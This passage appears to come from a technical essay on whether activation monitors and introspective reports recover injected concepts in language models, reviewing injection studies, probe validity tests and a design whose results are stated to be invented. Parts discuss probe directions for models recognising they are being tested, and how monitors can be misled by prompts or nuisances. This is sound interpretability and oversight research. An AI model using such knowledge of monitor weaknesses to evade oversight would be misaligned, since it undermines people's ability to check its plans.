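Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model output a claim of detection when nothing was injected. With injection at layer 30, Llama output such a claim on 31.7% of coherent trials and named the concept correctly on 12.9%. In Qwen, the rate of detection claims reached 53.9% at the best layer, but correct naming did not exceed 13.9% at any layer.

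The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of these guesses (75%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%, and "dog" ranked high in both models. Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is.

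If that conclusion is right, the models' reports recover neither the concept nor its region. But the scoring rules made near misses almost impossible to find. A language model graded the answers and was told to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, so "cold" would count as correct for snow, and "birds" for sparrow. An answer was wrong only if it was clearly unrelated. A model that recovered only regions would therefore have scored high on correct naming, with no near misses among its errors.

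Even under the lenient scoring, which also counted related concepts as correct, Llama named the concept correctly in only about two out of five of its claimed detections at layer 30. In the rest, its answer was unrelated or too vague to identify a concept. Splitting the "correct" answers into exact names and related ones would show how often the models had recovered only the region.

None of this is evidence that the signal was low rank. Lederman and Mahowald added the whole concept vector, so all of its detail was present at the injection layer. Later layers may have lost some of that detail, or the model may have failed to use it when answering.

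Their other experiments favour the idea that a default guess competes with the push from the vector:

- When Qwen guessed wrongly, the guess came about 12 words into its answer. Correct names came later, after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35.
- When the injection stopped before Qwen began to answer, it claimed detection nearly as often. With injection at layer 50 or later, however, it mentioned the concept much less often than when the injection continued.
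- When the researchers put the concept's name into the conversation beforehand, both models became better at naming it. Detection improved less.

It isn't clear why the default is "apple". Without injection, the probability of answering "apple" to "Name a word" is 97% for Qwen but 0.01% for Llama. Helpful-only Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusals, sometimes claimed to detect a concept when Lindsey had injected none, and "apple" was one of its two most common answers. A guess that a model also makes when there is nothing to read is weak evidence of how it encodes concepts. The same problem affected the verbalisers that often wrote "book" for unrelated secret words.

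### Choosing from nine concepts

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector. The model could still use the activations it had stored for that part. They then asked the model which concept they had injected and gave it a numbered list of nine concepts in random order, plus the option "no injection". "Apple" was not among the options. They read the answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the digits.

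Removing the vector before asking the question prevents it from directly influencing the answer. Because the list is shuffled and the model has to give the right number, it can't succeed just by being more likely to say the concept's name.

They also read probabilities from inner layers by applying the unembedding matrix to activations before the final layer. This technique, the logit lens, shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Information about the concept peaked around layer 62 of 64 and then dropped, so a monitor that read this layer could recover more information than one that read only the output.

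Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the mutual information between injected and reported concepts, the average number of bits a report provides about the injection. Perfectly identifying which of nine equally likely concepts was injected takes 3.17 bits. A prompt that briefly explained how the injection worked gave 0.61 bits. Adding a document arguing that models can introspect raised this to 1.05 bits, about enough to choose between two equally likely options. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits.

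This rules out the idea that the injection left only a generic disturbance. But mutual information doesn't measure how close the errors are to the right answer, or even whether there are any correct answers. A reader that always named the next concept on a fixed list would score the full 3.17 bits and be wrong every time. The individual concepts are more informative. These are the results for the prompt that gave 1.05 bits:

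| Concept | Reported when injected | Reported on average |
|---|---|---|
| programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On average, the correct concept received 30% of the probability, compared with 11% for random guessing. "Programming" and "truth" together received about three quarters of the probability given to wrong answers, about the same share as "apple" had in Qwen3-235B's free guesses. A model trained for coding might well default to "programming".

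Some wrong readings did land near the planted concept. When the model misread fear, it most often chose death. But it misread love as truth, and cats and bread as programming or truth. It hardly ever chose cats or bread, the only concrete objects on the list. If the readings had preserved broad categories, the model should at least have confused those two with each other.

The correct answers don't establish exact recovery either, because the nine concepts are mostly far apart. Correct answers would have required more detail if the list had also contained "software" and "mathematics".

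### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lederman and Mahowald found guesses unrelated to the injected concept, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered information about which concept it was. The studies measured different things:

| | Lederman and Mahowald | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vector present during the answer | yes, in most experiments | no |
| Form of the answer | free text | a number from a list |
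| What the researchers read | the words the model produced | probabilities, including those at inner layers |
| Number of concepts | 821 | 9 |
| Counted as correct | the concept or anything related | only the right option |

Information can be present in a model's activations without determining which word it writes first. A forced choice also picks up weak evidence that free text would not show. If an injection raised the probability of "love" from 1% to 5%, the model would almost always say something else, but a researcher comparing probabilities could detect the increase.

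Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The limit matters a great deal for whether models introspect but much less for monitoring, because a monitor needs the information to be in the activations, whether or not the model is aware of it.

The link between detecting an injection and identifying the concept is also uncertain. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection tended to improve identification too ($r = 0.68$). Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, showed no significant correlation, and their best prompts gave 0.92 and 1.19 bits, respectively.

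### Does an injection just make the model say "yes"?

To check whether adding a large vector to a model's activations makes the model more likely to agree with any question, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose answer is "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald obtained similar results for most of their 20 unrelated questions. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen answered "yes" in 22.7% of trials with an injection.

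Questions closer in form to the original were a harder test. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they would switch on the sensation of having hands in half of the trials, then asked whether it could feel that it had hands. At one combination of layer and strength, it said "yes" 29% of the time. With the same injection, it also agreed in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" as often when asked whether someone had injected a thought into a different model as when asked about itself.

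At some layers, the original question still produced more "yes" answers than any of these controls, and Lederman and Mahowald interpret the difference as real detection. In an earlier version of their paper, they also argued that the models have direct access to their own states, but they lost confidence in this when they found that prompt length could explain much of the evidence.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar result. Answers to questions with clear answers hardly changed, and random noise of the same size as a concept vector had almost no effect. But answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with a maximum of 39.1 for the question about injection.

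If a model says "yes" only because the injection has biased it toward agreeing, it still has to name something and can only give a default such as "apple". Such a guess doesn't count against the idea that monitors recover regions, because the model never read the concept. Nobody knows which "yes" answers are of this kind, so the 75% figure for "apple" can't be treated as an error rate for reading concepts.

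Models can also be biased towards answering "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise it, traces detection in Gemma3-27B to two sets of features. Later "gate" features produce "no" by default, and earlier "evidence carrier" features suppress them when there is an injection. Removing directions associated with refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Most of the missed injections had therefore left enough of a trace for the model to report them, so a model's "no" is weak evidence that a concept is absent. A "yes" doesn't establish that the model can tell which concept is present, because the study also found that a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept, although the mechanisms for the two may overlap.

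### Training a model to name what was injected

None of these models had been trained for the task. Training can make a model better at reading a planted concept without changing how researchers plant it. Lederman and Mahowald cite several studies that trained models to report on their internal states. In one of them, *Steering awareness*, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a model that could then name concept vectors it hadn't seen in training.

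Naming an unseen vector requires more than a memorised list of vectors and labels. Success at this task suggests that much of the failure in untrained models comes from the reader.

However, success on unseen vectors doesn't show whether similar concepts have similar vectors. A model can already turn its own emerald vector into the word "emerald", since it does this whenever it writes about emeralds. Fine-tuning might only teach it to do the same when asked about an injection. It could then name emerald correctly even if emerald's vector were arbitrary and unlike jade's. An outside monitor lacks this ability and would have to predict emerald's vector from those of other greens.

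## How can a geometric encoding be told from an idiosyncratic one?

Suppose a monitor often answers "jade" when the concept is emerald. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The encoding is geometric and the signal is low rank, so the detail that separates one green stone from another never reaches the reader.
- The encoding is geometric and the signal carries the detail, but the reader is too coarse to use it.
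- The encoding is idiosyncratic, and emerald's vector happens to lie near jade's. Most other concepts will have unrelated neighbours.
- Word frequency drives the errors. The reader falls back on common words, or mixes up words that are about equally common.

No single test separates all four. These are the predictions for pure cases, although a real monitor could combine several of them:

| Test | Geometric, low-rank signal | Geometric, coarse reader | Idiosyncratic | Word frequency |
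|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare confusions with an independent measure of similarity | errors follow similarity | errors follow similarity | no relation | any relation disappears after a frequency control |
| Decode concepts held out of training | right region, often the wrong member | right region, and the right member with a better reader | chance | a few common words |
| Give the reader more dimensions | exact accuracy rises | little change | real categories no easier than random groups | little change |
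| Train the reader on matched distractors | still close to guessing | large improvement | near distractors no harder than unrelated ones | the commoner word tends to win |
| Swap the part of the activation that the monitor reads | changes the category but not the member | changes the exact concept | works only for concepts used to find that part | no clear prediction |
| Repeat with new prompts, seeds and models | same regions | same regions, varying exact accuracy | new neighbours in each model | same favourite words from the same reader |

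### Comparing confusions with similarity

A confusion matrix records how often a monitor outputs concept $j$ when the true concept is $i$. If the encoding is geometric, the monitor should most often confuse concepts that are similar in meaning. The measure of similarity has to come from outside the activations, for example from people's ratings. Counting errors also avoids having to choose a metric, as comparing vectors directly would require.

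An ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence, because each concept appears in many pairs. A permutation test instead shuffles the concept names in one of the two matrices, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The real correlation should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. *Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence* (2026) uses such a shuffle to compare brain recordings with text.

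The shuffle doesn't deal with word frequency. One way to control for it is to fit the number of errors $n_{ij}$ with

$$\log \mathbb{E}[n_{ij}] = a_i + b_j + \beta\, s_{ij} - \gamma\,|\log f_i - \log f_j|.$$

Here $a_i$ accounts for some concepts being harder to read, $b_j$ accounts for some answers being common whatever the concept, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity in meaning and $f$ is word frequency. The default answers "apple" and "book" from earlier experiments would raise $b_j$ but not change $\beta$. The last term controls for frequency, which activations can encode. If all the birds in a test were common words and all the minerals rare ones, a reader that detected only frequency would confuse birds with other birds and minerals with other minerals.

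Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, made a related comparison for 5,000 nouns in eight language models. They gave each model a noun and asked which two of 16 others were most closely related to it, until every noun had appeared with every other. Two nouns counted as similar if the model made similar choices for them, with less weight on choices that were popular for every noun. These similarities helped predict how close the activations were for words left out of the fit, even after accounting for older word vectors and the other models' average geometry.

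That is good evidence against a wholly idiosyncratic encoding of common nouns. But the choices came from the same model as the activations, so they are not an independent measure of meaning. If the model wrongly treated two words as related, the mistake could appear in both its choices and its activations.

The confusion matrix also depends on the type of probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained ten linear probes and ten small neural networks to identify parts of speech from the same activations. The linear probes more often mislabeled adjectives as nouns, while the networks more often mislabeled singular names as plural when a word ended in "-s", as in "Environmental Systems Co." A researcher who used only one type of probe could easily mistake errors caused by the probe for properties of the model's encoding.

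### Memorised labels and unseen concepts

If a probe's training set includes every concept in the test, the probe can decode an idiosyncratic encoding by learning each vector separately. Hewitt and Liang invented the random-label check that Wang and colleagues use, and called it a control task. They assigned each word a random part-of-speech label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

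Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 possible labels. These are the results for its first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but far better at memorising the random ones. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on the real labels and 7.2 on the random ones, so in this case the limit affected an arbitrary code much more than a meaningful one.

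However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language and leaves a rather trivial task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs many examples to learn a rule then scores worse than one that learns it from few.

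A more direct test is to hold some concepts out of training, since memorisation doesn't help with words that were absent from it. The researcher describes each concept with a list of numbers, called a semantic code, which could come from people's ratings of how hard, green or alive it is. The researcher trains a linear map to predict the codes of the training concepts from their activations, then applies it to the activation for an unseen concept and picks the name whose code is nearest to the prediction. These picks should be right more often than chance if the encoding is geometric, but not if it is idiosyncratic.

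Brain researchers have used this method for years. *Teaching neural decoders with language* (2026) traces it to Palatucci and colleagues, who in 2009 decoded words from brain scans using a decoder that had not been trained on scans for those words. *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) describes a decoder that writes captions for what a person is looking at. When a whole category of images was left out of training, the decoder's captions for that category were still close to the correct ones.

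With language models, a good fit to the training concepts doesn't show whether the encoding is geometric. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and there is one average activation for each of 150 concepts, a linear map can normally match any codes exactly, including random ones. The test also needs a reader that learns about the encoding only from the training concepts. A verbaliser built from the same model doesn't meet this requirement, because it may name an unseen vector whether the encoding is geometric or idiosyncratic.

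### More dimensions and closer alternatives

A researcher can vary the rank by projecting the activations onto $k$ dimensions, retraining the reader and measuring its accuracy for each of several values of $k$. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) uses this kind of sweep, with ten values from 2 to 32, to find how many dimensions a model uses for one part of an algebra task.

Category accuracy will usually level off before exact accuracy, even under an idiosyncratic encoding, because there are fewer categories to choose from. Sorting the same concepts into random groups of the same size controls for this. If the encoding is geometric, it should take fewer of the leading dimensions to identify real categories than random groups, whereas the two accuracy curves should coincide if it is idiosyncratic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives how the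 error in decoding a coordinate should change with the number of dimensions, which gives a curve to compare against when a concept varies continuously.

A sweep can find a bottleneck only if the bottleneck lies between the activation and the reader. If an earlier layer has already merged emerald with jade, the reader can't separate them even with all 4,096 dimensions.

Matched distractors test the fine detail directly, but the reader can cause a failure, as it may have done for Denamganaï's NLA. Training a new reader on pairs of true and false descriptions makes a failure more informative. The descriptions in each pair should match in word frequency and style. Otherwise the reader can choose the one with more common words or more familiar phrasing. Denamganaï needed a control for this reason, and it reworded descriptions without changing their claims.

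### Swapping part of an activation

To find out whether a model uses a subspace, researchers can copy that part of one activation into another. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, a swap from an emerald text into a jade text gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_{\text{emerald}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{jade}}.$$

If the subspace contains everything that distinguishes the two stones, the model should now answer as though the text were about emerald. Swapping the complement instead, by copying $(I-P)\,h_{\text{emerald}}$, should have no effect. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) splits activations this way and also deletes the part inside the subspace to test whether the model depends on it.

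A swap that changes the output can still mislead about where a model encodes a concept. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for emerald and −1 for jade, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output, but is 0 for both stones. Replacing jade's whole activation with emerald's doesn't change the output. Swapping only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) turns jade's (−1, 0) into (0, 1). This changes the output because the second number is now 1, even though that number never carried information about the stones. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyses this illusion, in which a swap combines a direction that doesn't affect the output with one that does but is normally dormant.

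Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose using the effect of the whole swap as a reference. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, swapping along the other diagonal, (1, −1), changes the second number by −1, which cancels the change of +1. If a part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must push the output in the opposite direction, so the larger effect doesn't show that the part isolates the concept more cleanly.

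Distributed alignment search is a popular method that learns which subspace to swap. On a benchmark called CausalGym, it typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. Its usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect that the network itself produces, which removed most of the excess in their experiments.

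Other useful comparisons are a random subspace of the same rank and a subspace from a separately trained model. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses both when it deletes subspaces from a model that works in two languages.

A direction can also carry real information that the model doesn't use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies directions that predict when a model will give in to a user. In one model, the direction's score of 0.632 clearly beat a permutation test, but removing the direction did not change the model's behaviour. In another model, removing a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of giving in by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but the results show that a direction can beat a permutation test even if the model doesn't rely on it.

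### Other things a probe detects

If most of the emerald texts in a probe's training set are about jewellery, the emerald probe may partly detect jewellery and so respond to text about a ruby ring. That response could suggest that the model represents gemstones as a region, when it is only an accident of the training texts.

A score can detect one concept with perfect accuracy and still depend on another. Let $T$ be 1 for texts about emerald and 0 for others, and let $N$ be 1 for texts about jewellery and 0 for others. The score $T + 0.5N$ separates emerald texts from the rest perfectly, because it is at least 1 for every emerald text and at most 0.5 for every other text, but being about jewellery still raises a text's score by 0.5.

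Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls an unwanted attribute like this a nuisance and measures how much it affects probes. Each training set paired a target concept with a nuisance that agreed with it 90% of the time. Klein then used edited texts in which only the nuisance had changed, and divided the change in a probe's score by the score gap between texts with and without the target. The table covers only probes of Qwen2.5-7B activations whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best.

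| Target | Nuisance | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| sentiment about a restaurant's service | sentiment about its food | 54% to 83% |
| surgeon or nurse | gender | 9% to 42% |
| negative product review | writer refers to themselves | 11% to 22% |
| negative product review | negation, such as "not" | 3% to 12% |

For some probes, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way from one class to the other. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so accuracy could not be used to tell which probes were affected.

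The training data caused most of this. References to oneself are unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews, but when the training set correlated the two, probes relied on these references at least as much as on negation. When the target and nuisance were uncorrelated in training, the average change fell to 8% or less in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where it reached 28%.

Klein also reduced the problem by removing nuisance directions and choosing probes that worked on texts where the target and nuisance disagreed. For surgeons and nurses, this cut the change from 22% to 3% with almost no loss of accuracy. The method only helps with nuisances the researcher has thought of. Two language models checked the edits and accepted only 41% of the restaurant ones.

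The wording of the prompts can matter just as much. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions that supposedly show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each direction is the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and paired them in all 36 combinations, keeping the task text the same.

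Two directions calculated from the same pair of prompts on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the choice of prompts also changed whether the probe's score correlated positively with model size (21 pairs) or negatively (15 pairs).

The choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. Testing more prompts would improve the comparison between models, but testing more tasks with the same prompts would barely help. Noël estimates that researchers need about nine pairs if the models differ as much as published results suggest. Tests on two other model families supported the general conclusions, although the exact figures varied.

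Noël also made directions with no meaningful content by randomly switching which prompt in each pair counted as the test. Their scores were 70% to 116% of those in one published study. A simple word-counting classifier could separate the texts used for scoring almost perfectly, so a high score on them was weak evidence about the model's internal state.

Concept vectors could partly reflect the prompts used to calculate them. If the emerald and jade vectors come from one prompt and the crimson vector from another, the two greens may look similar partly because they share a prompt. Each concept should therefore appear in several prompts, with some prompts held out for testing.

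### Does the structure belong to the model or to its data?

A more basic objection is that activations can contain structure that comes from the data and that the model never uses. Suppose a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated. If every input lies on a complicated curve, the activations will contain a version of that curve. A researcher could find the curve and conclude that the model represents the relation between $x$ and $y$, although none of the model's computations depend on it.

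Texts about emerald and jade share many words, which may make their activations close. Even an untrained network can preserve much of the information in its input. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through one, a linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's trained first layer.

Training on text also tends to produce geometry that follows the statistics of the text. *Symmetry in language statistics* finds such structure in both word vectors and large language models, and reports that it persists under substantial changes to the co-occurrence counts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that averages over a body of text account for much of how a model's representations change from layer to layer. Similar concepts are therefore likely to have similar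 vectors, whether or not later layers use the similarity.

How much the objection matters depends on the monitor's purpose. A monitor that only needs to report the subject of a text can rely on structure that the model doesn't use. But a monitor meant to report what the model is planning could be seriously misleading if it picks up the subject of the text instead.

Interventions provide part of the answer. If changing the curve's shape in the activations never affects the output, the model isn't using it. An effect on the output is weaker evidence that the model does use the shape, because changing a direction that merely overlaps with one the model uses will also have an effect.

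Gradients contain information that activations alone don't. Suppose a layer has ten numbers and the rest of the model uses only one weighted sum of them. That sum may not stand out in the activations, but the gradient of the output always points along its weights.

Wang and colleagues use gradients to connect concepts with a model's training. They find a concept's subspace with a linear probe, then measure what share $\pi$ of the squared length of the gradients of the next-token error lies inside it. A random subspace of rank $k$ in $d$ dimensions would contain a share of $k/d$ on average, so they calculate

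$$\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

and subtract the same quantity for a control task with random labels. Wang and colleagues call the result Concept Energy. For example, ten dimensions out of 2,000 would contain 0.5% of the total by chance. If they contained 2%, the score before subtraction would be 2.

In Pythia-1B, a small language model, this measure was positive in about 90% of cases after the first few dozen training steps. For most of the 12 concepts tested, its first peak came before the period when probes improved fastest. For several, it then fell while the probes stayed accurate. A concept can therefore stay easy to decode after the next-token error becomes less sensitive to it. But the measure uses only the error for the token right after each activation, so it could miss concepts the model stores for predicting later tokens.

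### A worked design

The following experiment is an illustration, and all its results are invented. It combines the tests to separate the four explanations.

1. Choose 20 categories, such as birds, tools and gemstones, with ten concepts in each. Give every category a similar mix of common and rare words, and collect similarity ratings from people.
2. Write 40 texts for each of the 200 concepts. Use half for training and half for testing, with different prompts in each half.
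3. Hold out 50 concepts, two or three from each category. Train a reader on the other 150 to turn activations into semantic codes, and have it name whichever of the 200 concepts has the nearest code.
4. Train a stronger reader on the same signal, with extra practice at separating neighbours.

By chance, a reader would name the exact concept 0.5% of the time and the right category 5% of the time. Suppose the first reader is right about 30% of the training concepts under every explanation. The other results could look like this:

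| Result | Geometric, low-rank signal | Geometric, coarse reader | Idiosyncratic | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy, 150 concepts | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Category accuracy, 150 concepts | 90% | 90% | 33% | 33% |
| Errors that name one of the ten favourite answers | 5% | 5% | 5% | 75% |
| Exact accuracy with the stronger reader | 30% | 80% | 30% or more | 30% or more |
| Category accuracy, 50 held-out concepts | 85% | 85% | 5% | 5% |

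Category accuracy separates the two geometric cases from the others, while exact accuracy alone gives no information about the encoding. The 33% category accuracy in the idiosyncratic case is what random errors would produce, since 9 of the 199 possible wrong answers are in the right category.

The 150 concepts give 3,000 test readings, of which 2,100 are wrong. In the geometric cases, 1,800 of these errors fall in the right category, compared with about 95 if the errors are random. Each wrong concept in the right category is then about 127 times as likely to be chosen as each concept outside it, so $\beta$ in the earlier formula would be about 4.8. The 20 readings of one concept aren't independent, so the researcher should test this difference by shuffling category labels between concepts.

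The idiosyncratic and frequency cases both give 33% category accuracy, but the columns of the confusion matrix distinguish them. Random errors are spread evenly across the columns, while the errors of a reader that defaults to a few answers are concentrated in those answers' columns.

If the stronger reader identifies exact concepts more accurately, the original reader was too coarse. If it doesn't, the low-rank signal may lack the detail, or the stronger reader may still not be strong enough. The researcher can then give the stronger reader the whole activation instead of the low-rank signal. A jump in exact accuracy would show that the low-rank signal had lost the detail.

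The held-out concepts can also reveal a mixed encoding, in which emerald's vector has one part shared with other gemstones and another that is arbitrary and its own. A strong reader given the whole activation might then name 80% of the training concepts exactly and put 85% of the held-out concepts in the right category. But it could only guess among the ten members of that category, so it would name about 8.5% of the held-out concepts exactly.
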